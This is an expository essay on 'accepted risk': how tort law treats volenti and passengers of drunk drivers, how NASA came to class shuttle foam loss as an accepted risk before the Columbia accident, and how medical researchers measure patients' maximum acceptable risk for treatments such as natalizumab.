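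Cardozo cited the park's estimate that 250,000 people a year visited the ride, and he thought that so large a crowd was bound to have some accidents. He did not ask how likely Murphy had thought an accident was. He would have decided differently if the dangers had been hidden, or so serious that visitors would expect precautions against them.

His reasoning is more convincing for the Flopper than for Hamilton's car. Falling over was the point of the ride and could happen without any carelessness by the park. A lift home does not require a drunk driver, so a passenger can want the lift without agreeing to the driver's negligence.

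### The law now

In English law, the Road Traffic Act 1988 prevents a driver who must have passenger insurance from escaping liability by showing that a passenger willingly accepted the risk of careless driving, a defence known as volenti. Parliament had made a similar rule in the early 1970s, and in *Pitts v Hunt* (1990) the Court of Appeal held that the earlier rule excluded the defence. The passenger in that case still lost, because he had encouraged a drunk teenager to ride a motorcycle recklessly and so had taken part in the crime. The Act does not cover private flying, so a drunk pilot can still use the defence.

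A passenger who knows that the driver is drunk can lose part of their damages. In *Campbell v Advantage Insurance Co Ltd* (2022), a man suffered catastrophic head injuries in a car driven by a drunk friend. The trial judge found that he should have realised his friend was unfit to drive and reduced his damages by 20%. On appeal, his lawyers argued that he had been too drunk to choose. The court dismissed the appeal, although Fieldings Porter's *A Drunk Driver's Passengers May Be Negligent* notes that the court would not have blamed a passenger who was unconscious when others put him in the car.

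Outside road traffic, the defence survives in a narrow form. In *James v White Lion Hotel* (2021), a guest fell to his death from a hotel window. The hotel argued that an adult who chooses to run an obvious risk cannot sue anyone for failing to prevent it. The Court of Appeal ruled against the hotel, even though the trial judge had found that the guest recognised and accepted the risk of leaning too far out. Written waivers have also become weaker. The organisers of the race in *White v Blackmore* escaped liability because they had put up notices excluding it. A business can no longer exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, consumers do not accept a risk merely by agreeing to or knowing about a term that excludes liability.

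Most American states now treat an unreasonable decision to take a known risk as a form of fault. This fault reduces the damages, and in many states it defeats the claim if the claimant was mostly to blame. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, a claimant's own carelessness can still defeat the whole claim.

Cardozo's view survives mainly in sport. In *Knight v Jewett* (1992), a woman injured in a friendly game of touch football sued a player who had stepped on her hand. The Supreme Court of California held that players are not liable to one another for ordinary carelessness in the game, whether or not the injured player knew about the risk or agreed to it. Many states also enforce written waivers for recreational activities. English law would not allow a business to rely on such a waiver after a negligent injury. Syfert's *Jerry Maiatico v. Hot Shoppes, Inc* collects decisions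 from courts in Washington, DC, which require no particular wording but do require a clear intention to waive a negligence claim.

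## NASA's "accepted risk": foam loss before the Columbia accident

Judges had to work out what the passengers in the drink-driving cases had accepted, but NASA recorded the risks it accepted and officially classed them as "accepted risk". They included the insulating foam that kept falling off the space shuttle's fuel tank. On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after Columbia took off on mission STS-107, a piece of this foam hit its left wing. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas got in through the damage and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

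The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers began the mission believing that foam strikes did not threaten a shuttle's safety. A review eleven weeks earlier had reinforced this belief, even though its participants had agreed that foam was a danger and that NASA would fly anyway.

### From a breach of the design to an accepted risk

The shuttle's crew travelled in the orbiter, a winged vehicle attached to a large tank of very cold liquid oxygen and hydrogen. The tank was covered in foam because ice would otherwise have formed on it and could have broken off and hit the orbiter. The original requirements allowed practically no debris from the tank, so the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles and panels had to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, the energy of a one-pound weight dropped from 0.07 inches.

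Debris hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers later said they would have struggled to clear the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. The largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a mass of foam shaped by hand where struts joined the tank to the orbiter.

NASA usually classed a serious loss of foam as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant someone had to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. The reasons for closing these anomalies changed over the years.

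| Flight | What happened | What NASA recorded |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece of the ramp came off | Anomaly, closed after repairs to the orbiter |
| STS-35, December 1990 | Foam came off in about ten places | "Not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-50, June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece of the ramp area came off and caused the largest area of tile damage so far | "Accepted flight risk" in one office, "not considered a flight or safety issue" in another |
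| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam came off near the ramp | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
| STS-87, November 1997 | The orbiter came back with 308 dents | Anomaly, later closed as an "accepted risk" |
| STS-112, October 2002 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp hit a booster | No anomaly, only an "action" to find the cause |

After STS-7, NASA closed the foam-loss issue with paperwork that described the repairs to the tiles but did not mention any attempt to stop the foam from falling.

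The two entries for STS-50 contradict each other. NASA defined "no safety-of-flight issue" to mean that a threat was understood and did not endanger the crew or vehicle. It defined an "accepted risk" as a real threat that it understood, could not completely eliminate and considered tolerable.

The second definition also required that the circumstances behind the threat be "unlikely to reoccur". NASA's risk-acceptance statement therefore included a vague probability estimate, and a reader might, somewhat understandably, have taken "accepted" to mean "improbable". But the estimate covered the chance that the problem would happen again, not the chance that it would destroy an orbiter. It was also wrong for foam, which came off on most missions. The Board later found that the left bipod ramp alone had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. At that rate,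 the chance of at least one more loss in the next ten flights is 65%.

### The review before STS-113

After STS-112, the analysts who studied launch photographs recommended classifying the lost foam as an anomaly. Shuttle managers refused, the first time they had done so for a known loss of foam from the ramp. They told the tank project to report on the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

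Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying at the flight readiness review on 31 October. He stated in his slides that foam had caused no "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights, that experienced workers had applied it, and that nobody had changed the design over the last 60 tanks. The last claim was false. He also argued that the ramp was no more or less likely to lose foam than before, and concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". That phrase compares the next flight with earlier ones, whose risk nobody had established. If the risk on each earlier flight was 1 in 50, a flight with "no added risk" would also have a 1 in 50 risk.

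NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The Board called the calculation a sleight of hand. The office had counted only the 61 flights since the last ramp loss it knew of, and had treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose foam. One loss among 122 ramps, two per flight, is 0.8%, which is probably where the 99% came from. Even an accurate figure would have left out the chance that foam, once it fell, would destroy an orbiter.

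NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the argument. According to an engineering manager's later e-mail, the tank project was "severely wire brushed" for writing that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. The participants agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead, and managers signed the certificate for launch. The new label was more honest, but NASA did not change the tank or update the 1992 hazard report.

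### What 112 flights without a loss can show

Smelser's argument from 112 flights sounds reassuring. To see how much it proves, suppose that every flight has the same probability p of ending in a loss caused by foam, and that the flights are independent. The chance of n flights in a row without such a loss is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

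(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

For 112 flights without a loss, the rule of three puts the risk per flight at no more than 3/112, or about 2.7% (one loss in 37 flights), with 95% confidence. If the risk were higher, a run of 112 flights without a loss would happen less than one time in twenty. The record is compatible with a risk of 2.7%, but also with a risk of one in a million. Someone willing to fly at a risk of 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 flights without a loss before the record alone could justify flying.

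The calculation treats the 112 flights as repeated trials of the same equipment, but NASA had changed the ramp's design starting with tank 76. STS-112 used tank 115, so at most about 40 tanks of the newer design had flown. With 40 flights the limit rises to 7.5%.

Most of those flights also lost only smaller pieces of foam. Smelser counted three with a significant loss from the ramp. The shortcut 3/n fails for so few trials, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 63%. Three safe returns were therefore compatible with a large piece destroying the shuttle more than half the time. The Board eventually identified six ramp losses before Columbia's last flight, which lowers the limit only to 39%.

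The rule also counts a flight that barely survived as a complete success. In December 1988, debris hit Atlantis on STS-27R, made 707 dents and knocked off a whole tile. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later said that without the plate the heat might have burned through. If NASA had lost Atlantis, the same method would have given an upper limit of about 4.2% instead of 2.7%. The debris probably came from a booster's nose cap, whose material NASA then replaced, so the episode is better evidence of what debris can do to an orbiter than of how often foam will do it.

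A better estimate had been available since 1990, when Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck combined the chances that a tile would come loose, that its neighbours would follow, that heat would burn through and that a vital system would then fail. They put the probability of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, and attributed about 40% of that, or 1 in 2,500, to debris. The estimate may have been too low, and it did not cover the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, but anyone could see what it included and try to improve it.

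### How managers used the acceptance during Columbia's flight

Engineers noticed the foam strike the day after launch. On 21 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked what reasoning NASA had used to keep flying after STS-112. She had attended the October review. When she reread Smelser's slides, she wrote to her superior, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". But she was mainly worried about the next mission, which NASA would have to delay if the reasoning was unsound.

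The next day, Ham asked whether they could say that no foam from the tank could cause "safety of flight" damage. Lambert Austin, who was responsible for how the shuttle's parts worked together, answered "NO". He explained that the programme had considered this many times and always concluded that it could not rule out a catastrophe. So Ham had been correctly told what NASA had accepted.

Engineers and analysts tried three times to get pictures of the wing, which military cameras might have provided. Ham stopped the effort after asking several managers, who said they had no "requirement" for pictures. She never asked the team studying the strike. Those engineers now had to show that the danger was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. On 24 January, the managers heard that the engineers' analysis predicted no burn-through but contained "a lot of uncertainty".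 Ham summed up the strike as a matter of repairs after landing, and the official minutes omitted it. Mission Control had already told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

The Board thought that the October decision had influenced this reasoning. Anyone who argued that foam endangered Columbia would have been contradicting what people took to be the conclusion of the programme's most rigorous review, which many of them had attended. But the review had rejected the wording "not a safety-of-flight issue". That phrase is so easy to confuse with "accepted risk" that the Board's own report at one point gives it as the rationale the review accepted.

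The misreading was one of several causes. A tile expert whom managers trusted kept telling them that the damage would be minor, and the managers were under pressure to keep to a launch schedule for the space station. The engineers also had to model a piece of foam about 400 times larger than any used to test their software. Ham's e-mail suggests that a person can see that an old justification is bad and still feel reassured by the decision it supported.

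Even if everyone had remembered the October decision correctly, it would not have settled what to do about Columbia. Suppose that one flight in ten loses foam from the ramp, that one in ten of those pieces hits the orbiter hard, and that one in ten of those hits destroys it. Before launch, the risk of losing the orbiter this way is 1 in 1,000. Once engineers have seen a hard hit, it is 1 in 10. A manager could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second, especially when the next step is only to take a photograph. NASA had accepted the risk of launching with foam that might fall, but managers applied that decision to a shuttle that foam had already hit.

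Pictures might have led to a rescue. NASA later calculated that if managers had known of catastrophic damage before the seventh day of the flight, they might have been able to launch Atlantis in time to collect the crew. The Board called this "challenging but feasible".

### Challenger: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

NASA had made a similar mistake before it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters, and officials took those flights' safe return as evidence that the next one would be safe. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle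 every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA officials had written that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials' sentence could be read as an estimate or as a standard.

The later record fits the estimate of 1 in 100 much better than the estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 missions. The chance of at least two losses in that many missions is about 31% if the risk per mission is 1 in 100, and about 1 in 1.6 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

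Feynman also objected to how officials interpreted the damage. In one case, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a new bridge carries its expected load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

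The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance", and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board used the idea to explain both accidents. After the first O-ring damage or foam strike, engineers concluded that the design could tolerate it. They then treated the next case as expected, and when a worse one did no lasting harm, they widened what they counted as normal. Several trouble-free launches often followed each incident, so the danger did not seem to be growing. At each step, people used the earlier acceptance as evidence that the hazard was small, even though the damage they had accepted was a reason to doubt the design.

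Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Board objected that a roulette player knows he may die, whereas NASA's staff believed each launch was safe. That is a fair point about whether the staff were reckless, but Feynman's point about the evidence still holds, because a player who thinks the gun is empty learns just as little from surviving one shot.

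### What a sound acceptance would record

NASA's defenders can fairly say that a space programme has to accept some serious hazards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board itself wrote that to keep going into space "we must continue to accept the risks", and added in *Implications for the Future of Human Space Flight* that there was no alternative to riding on millions of pounds of burning propellant. The tank needed its foam because ice would have been dangerous too. The shuttle would never have flown if NASA had grounded it until every hazard was gone.

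This justifies accepting the foam loss, but not leaving its danger unmeasured. A useful record would first give an estimate of the risk, with its range. In October 2002, NASA could have written that the ramp had lost foam on at least four of about seventy flights with usable pictures, and that nobody knew how often a large piece would destroy an orbiter. The record would then show whether the estimate came from tests, a model or only a run of safe landings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that engineers should have given managers a range of uncertainty during Columbia's flight, and that managers should have demanded one.

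The record would also name the person who accepted the risk. Shuttle managers were responsible for cost and schedule but could also waive safety requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board preferred the US Navy's submarine programme, in which managers need approval from a separate technical authority to alter a requirement.

Finally, the acceptance needs an end date or an event that cancels it. NASA reviewed a hazard analysis when it changed a design, but had no procedure for reviewing one when something went wrong. A British employer must keep reducing a tolerated risk where practicable, whereas NASA could close a problem and leave it closed. If the 1992 acceptance had lapsed with the next large loss of foam, NASA would have had to make a new decision after STS-112, before launching STS-113 or Columbia.

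NASA does not always publish a risk estimate when it decides to fly. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) announced on 12 March that the agency's review had cleared a crewed flight around the Moon to proceed towards launch. KRDO reported that John Honeycutt, the chair of the mission's management team, gave no specific figure for the risk, although NASA had published figures for the shuttle and had put the risk for the Orion capsule at 1 in 125 before an uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA may well have had an internal estimate, but the public learned only that it had accepted the risk.

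The main worry was Orion's heat shield, which had not performed as intended on the 2022 flight. NASA decided to use the same kind of shield for the crew and change the flight path slightly. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had helped review the problem, told CNN that it was "a deviant heat shield", but he thought NASA understood what had gone wrong. Charles Camarda, another former astronaut, objected that NASA had not first tested the new path without a crew, according to Scientific American. NASA had at least investigated the cause and changed the flight, which it had not done for the foam before STS-113. One safe return could not settle their disagreement, since even a capsule with a 1 in 125 chance of being lost would very probably return safely.

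## Patients who state the largest risk they would take for a treatment

NASA's managers accepted the danger from falling foam without saying how high a risk would have stopped the launch. Patients make similar statements when they tell a doctor they would accept the risk of a drug or an operation, but the doctor can ask for the highest probability of harm they would accept. Medical researchers call this probability the maximum acceptable risk.

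Much of this research concerns natalizumab, a highly effective drug for multiple sclerosis (MS) that doctors also use for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. American regulators approved it in 2004. Doctors soon discovered that it could lead to progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection, as Berkovich, Riddle and colleagues recount in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Risk Perception in Patients Considering Natalizumab for Multiple Sclerosis*. Patients then had to decide how much risk of PML they would take to control their disease.

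### Raising the risk until the patient refuses

The standard gamble is the oldest of the usual methods. Suppose a woman has painful arthritis in both hips, and an interviewer asks her to imagine an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She would accept a 1% risk of death but not a 30% risk. She then accepts 10%, refuses 20%, and can't decide at 15%, so 15% is her limit.

A patient with arthritis says she would accept at most a 15% risk of death for a cure. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, her answer implies that life with arthritis is worth 0.85 to her, because an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death have an average value of 0.85. She would gain 0.15 from a cure (B) and lose 0.85 by dying (L). Since she would also lose the cure if she died, her threshold is B/(B + L), which is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.85), or 15%.

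Fox, Cosenza and colleagues (2016), in *A survey of risk tolerance to multiple sclerosis therapies*, adapted this method to a less dramatic choice. They described an imaginary drug that would halve a patient's relapses and reduce disability by 30%, and asked whether the patient would take it if it harmed 1 person in 1,000. According to Cleveland Clinic's *A window into patients' perceptions of the risks of multiple sclerosis therapies*, they then asked anyone who refused about a lower risk, such as 1 in 10,000. They continued until they found the patient's limit, then repeated the process for another side effect.

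The threshold technique works in much the same way, but it starts from a realistic treatment with several risks. For *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, researchers asked patients' close relatives to imagine that they had joint pain and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. A year of treatment would cut that chance to 20% but could cause three side effects. Participants chose between taking the treatment and doing nothing. The researchers then raised one risk if the participant chose treatment, or lowered it if they didn't, and held the other two steady until the participant switched. If someone takes the drug at a 2% risk of infection and refuses it at 4%, the largest infection risk they would accept is between those two figures.

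### Working out a limit from choices

In a discrete-choice experiment, patients repeatedly choose between two invented treatments, described by the same features at different levels. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much weight patients gave each feature, without asking them to state the largest risk they would take.

Suppose many patients choose between two drugs that work equally well, one with no risk of a fatal infection and the other with a yearly risk of 0.5%. If 73% choose the safer drug, the natural logarithm of the odds (73 to 27) is about 1. In the usual statistical model, this logarithm is the difference in value between the two drugs. Half a percentage point of risk therefore has a weight of −1, and a full point has a weight of −2.

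The patients then choose between two drugs with the same risk, one of which leaves them with moderate symptoms while the other brings remission, a period with few or no symptoms. If 82% choose remission, its weight is ln(82/18), or about 1.5. The maximum acceptable risk is the extra risk that exactly cancels this benefit:

1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 percentage points a year.

This is the ratio B/L again, with both quantities estimated from choices instead of prices. If half the patients had been tired and clicked mostly at random, both weights would have been smaller, but their ratio could have stayed about the same. Real experiments change several features at once, and a computer finds the weights that best fit all the answers.

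*Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* used this method for another bowel disease. Its estimates include the following limits.

| What the patient gains | Blood clots | Serious infections | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tablet instead of a drip | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| A 40% chance of lasting remission instead of 20% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| A 60% chance of lasting remission instead of 20% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

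When a treatment improves the chance of remission by twice as much, patients accept roughly twice the risk of infection or cancer. They accept less than half as much risk of cancer as of infection. But a patient who would accept either a 4% risk of infection or a 1.5% risk of cancer has not agreed to take both. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn that decision-makers can misread separate limits as acceptable in combination, because a patient has to take all of a treatment's risks together.

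A 2025 experiment on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, calculated limits for two risks together instead. According to *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, patients who were willing to trade would accept, for two more years without a relapse, up to an 8% risk of dying from the treatment if it carried no risk of a severe reaction requiring hospital care, or up to a 30% risk of such a reaction if it carried no risk of death. If the weight of each percentage point of risk is constant, they would also accept 4% and 15% together, but not 8% and 30%.

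### Crohn's patients and the risk of PML

Johnson, Özdemir and colleagues (2007), in *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences*, gave patients a series of choices between imaginary drugs. The drugs differed in how severe and limiting the patient's daily symptoms would be, whether the disease would cause serious complications such as bowel obstructions, the time between flare-ups, and whether the patient would need oral steroids. They also differed in the risks of PML, serious infection and lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

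Daily symptoms mattered most to patients. To go from severe symptoms to remission, they would accept an average yearly risk of 0.69% to 0.81%, depending on which of the three harms they risked. To go from moderate symptoms to remission, they would accept 0.39% to 0.55%.

An early report of the research, *Weighing Treatment Benefits Against Treatment Risks* (2006), covered 357 people from an online panel who said they had Crohn's disease. Their limits for the risk of death or disability from PML over ten years were 7.2% for patients starting with severe symptoms and 4.7% for those starting with moderate ones. Spread evenly over the ten years, these are about 0.74% and 0.48% a year, which agree with the later figures. Without the period, "I'd accept 7%" and "I'd accept less than 1%" sound like very different attitudes, so a stated limit should include the period as well as the harm and the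 benefit.

Patients whose illness affected their lives more accepted more risk, as did those who worried less about side effects. The link with worry is hard to interpret, because an unworried patient may be more willing to take a risk or may doubt that the stated figure applies to her. Even the lowest limit was well above the rate at which natalizumab had caused such harm. Three of the report's eight authors worked for Elan, which sold natalizumab with Biogen, so this result favored their employer.

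*Patients', Parents', and Physicians' Risk-Benefit Trade-Off Preferences for Crohn's Disease Treatments* compared 342 patients, 105 parents of children with Crohn's disease, and 315 gastroenterologists. The doctors accepted less risk for a young patient than for an elderly one. For a middle-aged patient, the highest yearly risk of PML they would accept rose from 0.16% to 0.76% as the benefit grew, and the patients' limits were similar. Parents accepted more risk than adult patients did to treat severe symptoms, but less to treat moderate ones.

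### The chance of death that kidney donors would take

Living kidney donors have an operation they do not need, for someone else's benefit. In *Understanding risk in living donor nephrectomy*, Maple, Hadjianastassiou and colleagues gave questionnaires to 61 people in London who had donated a kidney and 90 members of the public. Each person chose from a list the highest risk of death they would accept to donate.

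The actual risk is about 1 in 3,000, according to *Donor Autonomy and Self-Sacrifice in Living Organ Donation*. About three-quarters of participants would accept a higher risk. The most common answer, which 29% gave, was 1 in 2, or 1,500 times the actual risk. Previous donors answered much like the other participants.

Someone who answers 1 in 2 may mean "I would do anything for him", but the answer could also be a real threshold. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, and her kidney would give her brother ten more years. If she values his years as much as her own, her threshold is 10/40, or 25%. If she values his twice as much, it is 50%. Consistent with this reasoning, participants accepted more risk for a close relative, and some accepted more when the recipient's outlook was worse.

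People also accepted higher risks when the questionnaire gave the chance of survival instead of the risk of death. A 2,999 in 3,000 chance of surviving is the same as a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying, so a donor with a fixed threshold would give the same answer to both.

Donors also face a risk of later illness. Socha's *Measuring Risk Tolerance in Potential Living Kidney Donors* describes how Carrie Thiessen and colleagues showed 307 potential donors at three American hospitals a dot diagram and asked them to mark the highest risk of kidney failure they would accept. The researchers put the actual risk at 0.9%, and 96% of them would accept at least that much. Some mentioned that kidney failure is treatable, while those who wanted less risk mentioned their own health or the people they cared for.

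Nineteen people changed their answers during the interview. Those who lowered them had most often misread the dots as showing how certain they were about accepting a 0.9% risk. Candidates may also have worried that a cautious answer would prevent them from donating.

Doctors tend to set lower limits. In *Differences in tolerance for health risk to the living donor*, Young, Karpinski and colleagues (2008) asked 112 potential donors, 111 potential recipients and 51 transplant professionals for the highest risk of high blood pressure, heart disease or kidney failure in the donor that they would accept. The donors accepted significantly more risk than the professionals, and the recipients accepted the least. The three groups were about equally inclined to take risks in general. A recipient who refuses a kidney at a risk the donor would accept may not want to be responsible for the harm.

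Doctors do not apply one limit to every donor, either. Donating part of a liver carries a risk of death of about 1 in 200, 15 times that of donating a kidney, yet surgeons perform both operations. A patient with kidney failure can usually go on dialysis, while someone with liver failure may die soon without a transplant. People who want to donate part of their liver would accept much higher risks than their surgeons would. Psychologie Aktuell's *Living Liver Donors tend to altruism and high risk tolerance* reports that candidates in an American study were willing to accept a 90% risk of death for a spouse and 50% for a friend.

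### One infection and two very different answers

Among the 3,719 people with MS who completed the survey by Fox and colleagues, the median limits for the same benefit varied by a factor of 1,000.

| Harm | What patients might face | Median limit |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | A stay in hospital | 1 in 1,000 |
| Thyroid injury | Lifelong medication | 1 in 1,000 |
| Skin rash | A stay in hospital | 1 in 2,000 |
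| Liver injury | Blood tests | 1 in 10,000 |
| Kidney injury | Lifelong dialysis | 1 in 1 million |
| PML | Often death | 1 in 1 million |

This is broadly what one would expect from B/L when the benefit stays the same and the loss grows. But Berkovich and colleagues got a very different result for PML from the records of 100 patients considering natalizumab at one American clinic. Doctors there had asked each patient what level of risk they would accept for complete control of the disease. The average answer was 14.5%, which is 145,000 times the median in the larger survey.

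Berkovich and colleagues replied that their patients were thinking of nearly complete control, while the other survey offered only a partial benefit. This difference must explain some of the gap, but it cannot explain most of it. If acceptable risk rises in proportion to the benefit, complete control would have to be worth 145,000 times as much as halving relapses and reducing disability by 30%. Comparing an average with a median doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the lowest limit that any of the 100 patients gave was 1 in 1,000, while about three-quarters of the people in the larger survey would accept no more than 1 in 5,000.

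The two groups also differed. The clinic's patients were already considering a powerful drug, and some were taking it, whereas only about half the people in the survey were taking any drug to slow their MS. But the questions probably mattered too. Patients in the survey began with a risk of 1 in 1,000, and their median limits for infection and thyroid injury were exactly that. The clinic's patients were given no starting figure, but they had just estimated their own chance of getting PML, at 31.5% on average. After giving an estimate that high, a patient is unlikely to name one in a million as her limit.

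The clinic's results partly support this explanation. Patients whose education ended with high school estimated their risk at 44% and would accept up to 19%, while those with a master's degree estimated 7% and would accept up to 8%. However, older patients estimated a higher risk than younger ones but would accept a similar maximum, so patients were not simply adjusting their first estimate to reach the second number.

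Researchers have tested the effect of starting points more directly with the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. In *Influenced from the start*, moving from the lowest starting point to the highest changed the value people gave to a state of health by 0.19 on average. The same shift in a standard gamble would change the acceptable risk of death by 19 percentage points.

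Discrete-choice experiments avoid this problem because they have no single starting figure, but the range of risks shown to participants may still influence their answers. That range also limits how far researchers can trust the results. *Parent Preferences for Delaying Insulin Dependence in Children at Risk* estimated limits of up to 7.1% for serious infection but advised caution about any figure above 6%, because parents had not been shown a risk higher than that.

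Johnson and colleagues concluded that their Crohn's patients had well-defined preferences, and the patients did accept more risk for a larger benefit. This is good evidence that they were paying attention to the choices, but weaker evidence that the figure of about 0.75% is accurate. The surveys about self-driving cars showed that people can put risks in the right order without much sense of how large they are.

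### Small risks, and patients who refuse to trade

A 1% risk can seem much larger to someone who has already been unlucky. In *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, researchers interviewed 17 parents of children with this fatal muscle disease about a treatment with a 1% risk of death. Seven found the risk very worrying or unacceptable. Some felt their child was more likely than others to be the one in a hundred, because having a child with Duchenne was itself rare. One parent said, "we're always that one percent", but thought the family would still take the risk because the disease was so brutal.

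A parent who refuses for this reason may be willing to accept a 1% risk but think her own child's risk is closer to 10%, so her threshold may not be below 1%. Similarly, the Korean students may have doubted that the self-driving taxi was as safe as they were told.

Many other patients say that no risk is acceptable. At least a quarter of the people in the MS survey said this about PML. In a 2025 Chinese survey, *Patient preferences in the benefit–risk assessment of atopic dermatitis treatments in China*, 56% of people with eczema would not accept even a risk below 0.1% of a severe harm such as cancer in exchange for a nearly complete recovery, and only 15% fully accepted that risk.

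Few patients who answer "none" can mean it literally, since travelling to a clinic carries some risk of death. A patient may give this answer because every figure offered is too high, or because she wants the manufacturer to make a safer drug. Some may also have a very low limit above zero, since eczema is seldom life-threatening.

Refusals like these complicate the calculations, because only people who are willing to trade have a maximum acceptable risk. The myeloma researchers therefore sorted patients into groups. One group mainly tried to keep the risk of death as low as possible, another gave answers too inconsistent to use, and the 8% limit came only from the patients who made trades. Older patients without a university degree were more likely to avoid the risk of death than to trade.

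*Beware the Law of Averages*, an earlier study of Crohn's disease, reached a similar conclusion. It found three groups of patients with very different limits on the risk they would take. As with the answers about skiing, an average might have suited none of them.

### Do the limits last?

The largest risk a patient would take can change with the state of her illness. Healio (2016) reported on an experiment in which Meenakshi Bewtra and colleagues asked 202 people with inflammatory bowel disease how much risk they would take to delay a relapse. Patients in remission would accept more risk than those with symptoms, perhaps because they had more to lose from a relapse.

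Taking a drug may also change the largest risk a patient will accept. Tur, Tintoré and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, found that patients on natalizumab were more willing to accept risk than patients on other drugs. Berkovich and colleagues cite two surveys by Christoph Heesen and his co-workers. In the later one, 40% of patients on natalizumab said they would not stop even at a 25% risk of PML. Berkovich and colleagues argue that patients cannot judge a drug's benefit properly until they have tried it. That may be right, but patients who already accept more risk are also more likely to choose natalizumab. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they started the drug.

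A patient's stated limit is a doubtful guide to whether she will stop taking a drug when its risk rises above that limit. *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason* followed people on natalizumab and found that decisions to stop depended less on their calculated risk of PML than its authors had expected. The views and experiences of patients and their neurologists mattered more. The stated limit could still be accurate, because a patient compares it with the risk she believes she faces, which may be far from the calculated one.

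### How American regulators use the answers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers studies of this kind when it weighs the benefits and risks of medical devices. On 30 March 2026 it published guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, which replaced the August 2016 version. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Presses Forward on Incorporating Patient Preferences in Device Decision Making* (2026), companies do not have to submit patient preference information, but the agency may find it valuable.

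The guidance now explicitly covers more kinds of decision, including applications for devices that resemble ones already on sale, applications for some entirely new types of device, and enforcement decisions about products patients already use (Exponent, 2026). It also gives more detailed advice on when to involve patients in designing a study. Because it concerns devices, it does not set a procedure for drugs such as natalizumab.

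A regulator who knows only the average limit can easily make the wrong decision. Suppose an implant has a 2% risk of a serious complication. A third of patients would accept a risk of up to 4% for its benefit and the rest only 0.25%, so the average limit is 1.5%. A regulator who saw only that average might reject the implant, when it could instead approve it with a clear statement of its risk and let each patient decide.

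### Before and after the question

A doctor who hears "I'd accept the risk of PML" does not know whether the largest risk the patient would take is one in a million or 45%, the highest limit anyone at the clinic gave. Asking for a figure gives the doctor a rough limit for that harm and that benefit, though asking in another way might have produced a quite different one. The doctor still does not know how likely the patient thinks PML is.

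The clinic's patients show why it is worth asking about both. Their actual risk averaged 0.01% (1 in 10,000), but they thought it was 31.5%. Most of them (63%) said they relied mainly on how concerned their doctor had seemed about PML. This group estimated the risk at 42% on average, about 3,000 times their actual risk. They took a doctor's worry to mean that the probability was high, just as people who hear "I'm fine with it" assume that the probability is low.

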